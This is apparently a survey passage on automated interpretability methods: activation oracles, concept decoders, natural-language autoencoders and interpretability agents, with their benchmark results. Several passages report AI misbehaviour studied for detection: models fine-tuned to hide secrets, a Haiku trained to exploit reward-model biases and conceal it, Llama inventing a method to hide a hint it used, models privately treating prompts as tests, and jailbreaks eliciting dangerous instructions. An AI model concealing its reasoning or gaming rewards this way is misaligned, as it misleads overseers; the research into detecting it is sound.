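The tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. The oracle needed only one question, while the earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines. However, Karvonen and colleagues used validation data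 to choose the better of two questions. Techniques that used only the model's inputs and outputs still beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

An activation oracle often gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't reward it for expressing doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also finds faults in the standard training data and the prediction task. It recommends training on better conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and text that the subject model wrote. However, it expects the largest gains from a better task that needs no labels.

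### Passing the answer through a few concepts

An oracle's answer does not show which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this with a narrow channel between the activations and the answer. Their team, at Transluce, built an encoder with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the space of activations. For an activation a, it computes

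a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ and b measure how strongly each concept is present, TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero, and W₂ turns those 16 into a new vector, a′. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, receives a′ and a question but not the original vector a. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

The training signal came from ordinary web text. The program split each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first two. The decoder received the encoded activations from the second piece and learned to predict the third. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as the user's employment. On gender and age, which this training had excluded, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA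 explainer with access to the full activations.

The narrow channel sometimes lost important information. The team collected prompts that trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while the other methods did so less than 30% of the time. On a more complicated trick, removing the channel at test time more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

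People can check the decoder's answer against the 16 concepts behind it. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. This is weak support, because the same description begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on many other prompts. The evidence is stronger in a second case. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

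More training made the concepts easier to describe, but their scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them. The autoencoders' features were also better at identifying concepts that the team had added to the activations.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

All of these explainers need examples with known answers at some stage, which limits them to questions that researchers thought to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead judges a description of an activation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this method as an autoencoder with plain English in place of the usual code.

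The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only z and returns a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the subject model, and training tries to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

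1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

This objective does not require z to be readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team at Anthropic first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each text. Training on these summaries brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries also introduce biases, which the team did not study closely.

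Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This is good evidence that the two models had not developed a private code that hides signals in the wording of ordinary-looking descriptions. The team also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

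Many individual claims in the descriptions are false. On a passage about Korean history, one description cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims did not fall during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a scoring program used a description of an activation to pick it out of 40 candidates. The program was right 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. But making one claim in the description false increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between vectors, by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

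The geometry shows why the error changes so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the direction of the miss. For an exact right angle, the new error α satisfies

cos α = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives α ≈ 22.06°. Training therefore strongly rewards a description that fits this activation better than others, but hardly punishes a single false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The difference was too noisy to check claims one by one.

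Reading the descriptions for themes can still produce useful hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team also looked for descriptions that treat a conversation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such description among those of 50 sampled tokens. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The percentages depend on how many tokens the team sampled, so they are useful for comparing evaluations but don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

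Explaining activations this way takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 580 GPU hours. Each activation then needs a description of about 500 tokens, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens. The team considers much longer transcripts impractical.

### Does a model explain itself best?

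Most of these explainers begin as copies of their subject model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) tests whether this gives them an advantage. It fine-tunes several models to predict which inputs activate a subject model's features and how the subject's output changes after activation patching or when part of the input is missing. The subject model stays fixed in every case, so "self-explanation" here means that a fine-tuned copy explains the original.

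For the first task, the subject was Llama-3.1-8B, and the training answers were existing descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders. The table shows how closely the new descriptions matched the existing ones for features not seen in training, as judged by a language model, and how well the new descriptions predicted activations. The last column covers whole activations, which the training did not include. All scores are out of 100.

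| Explainer | Agreement | Prediction, features | Prediction, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

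The model's copy did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama, especially on whole activations, where both did worse than the untrained copy. The copy's advantage seems to come more from having activations similar to the model's than from any special access to itself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, did just as well as the copy. The 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly when the team first trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to its own.

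The copy's descriptions also predicted the features' activity slightly better than the existing descriptions, which scored 43.3. The improvement probably came from random errors in the training answers cancelling out.

In this experiment, with 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66%. A researcher could therefore search for descriptions of about a thousand features in each layer and use the explainer to describe the other 130,000, with some loss of quality.

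The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the subject. In one, the explainer had to predict how Qwen's completion of "Paris is the capital of" changes when activations from the same sentence about Rome are patched in. A trained copy of Qwen gave exactly the right answer 64.0% of the time, Llama 54.1% and an untrained copy of Qwen 5.0%. In the other, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict how removing the hint would change the answer. The trained copy scored 83.4%, Llama 58.1% and the untrained copy 8.9%. But the explainer received the question as text, so a copy of Qwen could work out what it would answer itself. Its lead on this task may therefore be weak evidence of an ability to describe internal computation.

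### Answers that don't need the activations

An explainer may also answer correctly after recovering only the words of the input from the activations. Suppose it receives the activations for "the World Cup winner Italy" and has to name the country's currency. It could recover the word "Italy" and supply "euro" from its own training. The answer would be right even if the subject model had never represented the currency.

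*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six kinds of fact, including currencies and athletes' sports. Pan and colleagues had used the same task as evidence for their method, which beat simple classifiers trained on the activations by 32.2 percentage points. The 2025 paper trained explainers by this method and compared them with the same language models given only the text and the question. For Llama 3.1 8B, both were right 64% of the time on average. For Ministral 8B, the explainer was right 61% of the time, and the model given only the text and the question was right 68% of the time.

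A second control tested whether activations contain enough information to recover the text. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave Llama the reconstruction and the question. Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of fact, was again about 64%. The explainer's success on this task is therefore no evidence that it does more than recover the text, though this result doesn't prove that it works that way.

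The explainer needs to decode the activations to some extent. When the researchers trained Ministral to explain Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of fact, although Ministral can answer many of the questions on its own. It apparently failed to recover even the subject of the question. Replication is also uneven. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that the LatentQA method could not be reproduced with its released code and trained model.

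A fairer test needs a fact that is missing from both the text and the explainer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned a subject model on biographies of invented people, then gave the model only a person's name. LatentQA explainers did not do significantly better than chance. When their own knowledge differed from the subject model's, they tended to answer from their own.

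Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of this test. They fine-tuned subject models on 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, so its training could not have supplied these facts. It had to name the attributes from the activations for "My name is Maria Silva". On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These answers must draw on the activations, but they were usually wrong, even though the subject models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly. The secret-word test also supports the conclusion that the oracle uses the activations, since the secret word was missing from the prompts too.

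Tests of predictive concept decoders differ in whether the decoder could have recovered its explanation from the prompt's text. In one, Llama had to find a large prime number, and the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" that gave the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever method, while the decoder usually revealed the hint. But the hint was in the prompt, so the decoder could have recovered it from the text. In a better-controlled test, the prompt was only "Hi.", and researchers added a direction for one of 58 concepts to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than a LatentQA explainer or Llama itself.

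For natural-language autoencoders, the corresponding worry is that the verbalizer copies the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the verbalizer cannot copy everything, because the texts are longer than the descriptions, but they did find whole sentences repeated word for word. The results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) show that a high reconstruction score can come largely from copying. In a version whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

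These autoencoders do have one protection against guessing, because the verbalizer receives no question that could suggest an answer. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian does suggest one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points, and one oracle's explanation of an answer about electronic locks was a made-up story about brand names.

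The verbalizer can still draw on its own knowledge. The team tested its autoencoder on a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. This Haiku had also learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Some descriptions named the invented study, and automated investigators that used them identified the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this Haiku, so it could have known about the study without finding it in the activations. Running it on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to separate the two possibilities. Verbalizers for a later layer started with the same knowledge but did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations matter.

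## Agents that design their own experiments

In interpretability, an *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It forms hypotheses about part of the subject model, calls programs to run experiments, reads the results and revises its hypotheses. Unlike a trained explainer, it can run tests before it answers. It also chooses its next test after seeing the last result, whereas in most of the searches described so far, researchers fixed the tests in advance, such as cutting every edge in turn. The agents in this section rely on tools that people built, unlike agents that invent new methods.

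Suppose a neuron in a vision model responds to dogs, but only if the picture also contains a leash. The images that activate it most all show dogs on leashes, so they fit three descriptions equally well:

| Picture | "Dogs" | "Leashes" | "Dogs with leashes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a leash | Active | Active | Active |
| Dog alone | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Leash alone | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

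If the images that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs on leashes, a program that only labels those images has to guess whether the unit responds to the dog or the leash. An agent can test an image of a dog alone and one of a leash alone to find out which description is right. These extra tests add nothing when the starting evidence already supports only one explanation, so an evaluation can show the value of letting an agent choose its own tests only on cases where that evidence fits several.

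### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind for vision models. In an earlier benchmark called FIND, some of the same researchers had given a language model black-box access to functions it had to describe. MAIA can also measure the activations of single neurons. It runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and experiments by writing short Python programs.

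One part of MAIA's software returns a neuron's activation on any list of images and marks the regions that activate it most. The other part is a set of tools. MAIA often begins by fetching the 15 images from a large collection that activate the neuron most. It can also generate new images from a text prompt or edit existing ones, for example to put antelope horns on a horse. Finally, it can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, describe what a group of images has in common. This guards against confirmation bias, because a model whose working hypothesis is "dogs" may report dogs in images that don't contain them.

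The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared its descriptions with MILAN's and, for a quarter of the neurons, with descriptions by human experts who used the same tools. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that should not, for a total of 42 prompts per neuron across the three descriptions. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it least. The team generated the images and measured the neuron's response. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's on all three models and often about as well as the experts'.

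This procedure is better at comparing descriptions than at finding what they all miss. If a neuron responds to both trains and musical instruments but every description mentions only trains, the test images may contain no instruments. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore also used a program that detects objects in images to build 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only in the presence of another, like the dog and the leash. MAIA again did better than MILAN and about as well as people. But MILAN is an older and much weaker model than GPT-4V, so MAIA's advantage over it could come from the experiments, the better explainer, or both.

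Rott Shaham said in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that the goal was an AI researcher that could run such experiments autonomously. MAIA fell short of that goal because, according to the paper, people still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from small samples.

Later systems kept the design but changed some details. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its code can reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA to label visual concepts. The agent is instructed to prefer small experiments with one to three prompts or edits, and a further prompt makes it conclude after 25 rounds. These limits suit a small model that can read only a little text at once,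 but they also increase the risk of drawing conclusions from too few images.

### Finding a feature before explaining it

MAIA has to be told which neuron to study, but a user who wants to know how a model handles Spanish may have thousands of features to choose from. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses two agents under a supervisor. FeatureFinder looks for relevant features, and FeatureExplainer describes them.

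FeatureExplainer starts with a description written in one step from the feature's top examples. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs the subject model on them, and scores the description on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in average activation between the two sets. The agent then revises the description based on its weakest scores and repeats the process. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

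The main result is how often a revised description ranked above the first one. The same language model wrote both, so a difference between models can't explain the result, as it could in the comparison between MAIA and MILAN.

| Explainer | Features | First description won | A revision won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

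Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently helps, but the win rates can't show how much, because one first description competes with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would win 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, while GPT-4o mini's first description won nearly 40% of the time, rather than 20%. The revisions tend to resemble one another, which lowers the rate expected by chance. If all four always had the same score, they would win only half the time, so the chance rate is between 50% and 80%.

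One case study shows how noisy the scores are. The first description of a feature in Gemma 2 2B mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the text was informal French. All four revisions corrected this. Two of them had almost the same wording but ranked first and fourth. For the top-ranked revision, the prompts that should activate the feature scored 2.53 standard deviations above the other prompts, while for the fourth-ranked one they scored 0.72 below. Most of that difference probably came from the test prompts. The same measures guide the revisions and pick the winner, so the winning score also needs to be checked on fresh prompts.

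A fair test of autonomy would also give both methods the same budget. On average, FeatureExplainer made 13 calls to a language model per feature, used 23 times as many tokens as the one-step method and cost 34 times as much, though still only $0.006 with GPT-4o mini. For the same money, a program could write many descriptions in one step and keep the best, as Transluce did to train its explainer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compare their agent only with a method that writes a single description.

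FeatureFinder relies more on statistics than on an agent's judgement. It records every feature's activation on groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and looks for features that are much more active on one group than on the rest. A language model then screens these candidates. For Arabic and Hebrew, only 6 of 3,394 candidates survived. For all five language families, the surviving features activated significantly more on the matching languages than on random text. This is expected, because the program selected them for a difference of this kind.

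A comparison with earlier manual work is more informative. Gao and colleagues had spent about a day identifying four neurons that help a small model close quotation marks in Python code. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes. However, the people who chose its 16 groups of prompts had included one for single-quoted strings and one for double-quoted strings, which pointed it towards these neurons. One of the neurons it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so it doesn't distinguish the groups. The user's choice of groups limits what FeatureFinder can return, just as Network Dissection's list of concepts limited its labels.

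### Repeating six circuit analyses

Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on a harder job, explaining what each part of a circuit does. They used six published analyses. Two cover the names task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four cover Greater-Than, three-letter acronyms, the colours of objects in a list, and which box holds which object. The researchers gave the agent the published components, so it didn't have to find the circuit.

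The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one attention head or MLP at a time. It begins with 20 prompts for the task and some initial results for ten of them. In each round it interprets the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests experiments. It has four tools:

- The *logit lens* converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token.
- Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a head attends to.
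- Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second prompt, which the agent can write itself.
- The last tool lists the position of every token, so that the agent can aim the other tools correctly.

The instructions require the agent to use activation patching before it reaches a conclusion, because attention patterns alone can't show that a head affects the output. Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups the components by function without running further experiments.

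In the baseline, the same model receives results from all the tools at once, with randomly chosen prompts for patching, and writes a description in a single pass. Another language model, GPT-5, judges each description by picking the published group that best fits it. The answer counts as correct if the component belongs to that group. A separate score measures how well the system's groups match the published ones, regardless of their names.

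Over three runs on each task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, or about 14 per component, in an average of 4.5 rounds. It did about as well as the single-pass baseline. Both came fairly close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently.

The extra experiments may still have been useful, because the scoring left little room for them to raise the agent's score. The agent began with much of the evidence that the baseline received. The judge also chose from a short list of groups, only two for Greater-Than and at most seven for any circuit, so a rough description was often enough. On the names task, the agent tested whether a head behaved the same way when the sentence ended in "talked to" instead of "gave a drink to", or when it concerned companies instead of people. These are good tests of whether a description holds more widely, but a more accurate description would not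 score higher if the judge had already put the earlier one in the right group.

Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to refine hypotheses a key advantage, but their comparison can't confirm this. The agent may have understood the heads better in ways that the judging didn't capture, or it may have made thousands of tool calls to reach the same understanding.

### When the published answer is wrong, or already known

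Agents are also scored on the assumption that the published analyses are correct. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which copies information from one token to the next. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of them. The head could still play its published role on the names task, which differs from ordinary text. But an agent could lose marks for noticing the inconsistency and giving a more careful description. The team found similar problems with several heads in the box-tracking circuit.

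The opposite problem is that a model may know the published answer before it runs any experiments. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the names task, it listed heads by number and explained their roles. It correctly named the three Name Mover Heads and the four S-Inhibition Heads. Its only mistake in the groups quoted in the paper was adding two heads to the Duplicate Token group. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

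This was easy to miss during the experiments because Claude never stated that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and its results were imperfect even though it knew the findings. A model can also have an advantage without having memorised a paper. Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one for tracking boxes, apparently because there are few plausible ways to do such a task.

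To separate recall from reasoning, the researchers corrupted the results that Claude received on the names task. Each result became

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result,

where α = 0 leaves the result unchanged and α = 1 replaces it completely. An agent that ignored its experiments and relied on memory would do about equally well at every value of α. In fact, the accuracy of both systems fell sharply once α rose above 0.7, so they must have been using the results.

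Accuracy hardly changed at lower values of α. This could be a sign of memory, but the original pattern may also have remained visible. Suppose the logit lens gives the right name a probability of 0.8 on each of ten prompts, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to a different random token each time. At α = 0.7, the right name still has a probability of at least 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The random token has about 0.56, but it changes from prompt to prompt. The right name stands out on all ten, so a careful reader could find the pattern without having heard of the circuit.

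The sharp drop at high noise could also mean that Claude uses the results to decide which of the roles it remembers best fits a head. That would depend on the evidence but be much easier than discovering the roles. An unpublished circuit would be a better test, but there would be no human analysis to compare the agent's answers with.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human analysis. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the weights that determine where a head attends, known as the KQ circuit, and the other exchanges the weights that determine what it writes, known as the OV circuit. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

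d(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV)].

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a swap. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, JSD = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), where D is the KL divergence. JSD is the same whichever set comes first. The team averaged JSD over 40 examples of each task.

A *silhouette score* then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

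(b − a)/max(a, b).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the averages over all heads. Greater-Than is missing, probably because all the attention heads in that circuit belong to a single published group.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Single pass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
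| Names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, which is some evidence that the measure detects real functions. Both automatic systems score between the random and published groups or roughly match the published ones. The agent's mean is higher than the single pass's on the two names circuits but lower on the other three, so this measure doesn't show a consistent benefit from autonomy either.

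Scores varied a lot between runs. The best grouping of the acronym heads had a silhouette score of 0.30 for both systems, well above the published grouping's 0.16. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the silhouette score to choose the best of several runs, which would make it the score for a search. That would work well on the names task in GPT-2 small, where groupings with higher scores agreed more closely with the published groups (a rank correlation of 0.74). On the same task in Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03.

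The measure has gaps that a search could exploit. It scores the groups but not the descriptions, so a system could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do. It may also treat two heads as similar because neither has much effect on the output. Backup heads make this more likely, since they can compensate for a swap. The measure also doesn't assess how an agent reached its conclusions. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

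### A proposal for agents that also correct models

Fazl Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, proposes a larger role for agents but reports no results. Under the proposal, a doctor who doubts a medical model's advice could ask why the model gave it, receive an explanation in medical terms and tell the system to correct a mistake.

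The plan has three parts: the subject model, an *investigator* trained like a LatentQA explainer to answer questions about activations, and an agent that turns the doctor's requests into experiments and edits. If the doctor asks why the model advised against surgery, the agent would propose several mechanisms, look for the components responsible and design tests to tell the mechanisms apart. For example, if a component might represent either age or medical risk, the agent could test it on an elderly patient with few risk factors and a young one with many. The agent would then explain the result to the doctor. If she asked for a correction, it would try several edits on test cases and choose the one with the fewest side effects. The edit would change the weights permanently. Further steps would be to check whether the correction worked, watch for invented facts and test whether clever prompts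 or more training could bring the old behaviour back.

Researchers already have tools for parts of this plan, including circuit searches, trained explainers and methods for editing individual facts, but other parts have no working method yet. As Barez acknowledges, no method is guaranteed to find every pathway behind a behaviour, and it is hard to verify whether an explanation is faithful. There is also no established way to stop many permanent corrections from interfering with one another. Translating components into medical terms would require either a formal map of medical concepts or a lot of feedback from doctors.

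Barez proposes judging whether an explanation is faithful by what happens when someone acts on it. If an edit based on the explanation fixes the error, he argues, the system had found the right components. This is a stronger test than plausibility, but an edit can work for the wrong reason. For example, damaging a component that every surgical recommendation depends on could also remove an unwanted influence of hair colour. In one proposed check, the system would change the model's weights until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters, and then ask the investigator again. The second "no" would be even weaker evidence, because the weights were changed to produce that answer. Changing the hair colour in patients' records and comparing the recommendations would be a more independent check.

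Permanent corrections also depend on the expert being right. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suspects a lung infection, and the system corrects it towards jet lag. But long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which can cause the same symptoms, so making this edit permanent could make the model more dangerous for later patients. Barez lists unreliable and conflicting experts among the open problems.

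The agenda proposes to test the system on models with planted defects, such as hidden triggers and biases, as some auditing experiments already do. The main measure would be how many errors experts catch with the system's explanations, compared with the model's outputs alone or other interpretability methods. This would show whether the explanations help people, which has not been tested for any of the agents above. None of the proposed comparisons runs the same tools in a fixed order, so the results would not isolate what the agent contributes.

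## Searching for better interpretability methods

MAIA and the other agents use tools that people built to explain one model at a time. A search can also look for better tools. Its candidates are then methods, such as a recipe for training sparse autoencoders, and it scores each method by the average quality of the explanations it produces:

F′, λ′ ∈ argmax { (1/n) Σⱼ Q(F, λ, Mⱼ) : F ∈ 𝓕, λ ∈ Λ(F) }.

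This is Auto-WEKA's formula with explanation methods F replacing learning algorithms, models Mⱼ replacing data splits, and the quality Q of the resulting explanation replacing the loss. This kind of search is the closest counterpart of AutoML in interpretability, because people reuse an explanation method on new models just as they reuse a learning algorithm on new data. A program can therefore test the selected method on models and tasks not used in the search, but someone still has to decide how to measure Q.

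### AutoXAI

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, introduced AutoXAI, which chooses an explanation method and its settings for a user. The user picks a question, such as "Why this prediction?", and a form of answer, such as a list of influential features. AutoXAI discards methods that can't give this kind of answer, tunes each of the others by Bayesian optimisation, and ranks the results by

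A = (1/c) Σ w_q s_q.

Here s_q is the rescaled score on the q-th of c measures, and w_q is the weight that the user gives to that measure.

In the main test case, a physician wants to know why a neural network makes a particular prediction about how a patient's diabetes will progress. The data cover 442 patients with ten features each. The search space contains two methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, records the network's predictions for them and fits a simple linear model to those predictions. Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model, but its coefficients are Shapley values, which divide the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The search space also includes settings such as the number of features in the explanation and the number of altered copies.

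AutoXAI scores robustness (whether similar patients get similar explanations), fidelity (whether the explanation predicts how the network's output changes when the input changes) and brevity. The physician weights them 1, 2 and 0.5, respectively.

| Method | Features in explanation | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
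| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |

LIME clearly beats SHAP here, but the ranking of its three versions depends on the weights. If the physician lowered the weight on brevity from 0.5 to 0.4, the explanation with three features would rank first, and at 0.2, the one with five features would. Few users could say in advance which weights they want. Cugny and colleagues accept this and expect the physician to look at explanations of several lengths before choosing.

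On a second diabetes data set, LIME still ranked first, but SHAP did better among explanations with five features. The best method can therefore depend on the data and the settings, so it makes sense to repeat the search for each new model. Repeating it is practical because AutoXAI stops a measurement once its value settles and reuses intermediate results. These shortcuts cut the time to measure LIME's robustness from 488 seconds to 1.2 seconds and changed the score by about 4%.

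The physician is fictional, and no real users judged whether the winning explanations helped them. AutoXAI is also limited to methods that people have already written.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders

Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders do a similar search by hand. They change the penalty or the activation function, train a new autoencoder and keep the change if the score improves. The usual score is the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) describes how an autoencoder could score perfectly without explaining anything. If its dictionary were unlimited, it could reserve one entry for every possible activation and reconstruct each one exactly with a single active feature.

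Their benchmark has eight measures. One is *loss recovered*, which shows how well the subject model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations:

(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀).

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. If these were 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score would be 0.95. The other measures include:

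- *Sparse probing* tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few features.
- *RAVEL* tests whether changing features alters one fact and leaves related facts alone, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates the city with French.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It tests whether deleting the features for gender makes the classifier better at recognising professions.
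- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether deleting the features for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others.

The remaining three measure how well automatic descriptions predict a feature's activity, how often a narrow feature absorbs part of a broader one, and whether suppressing features can remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model.

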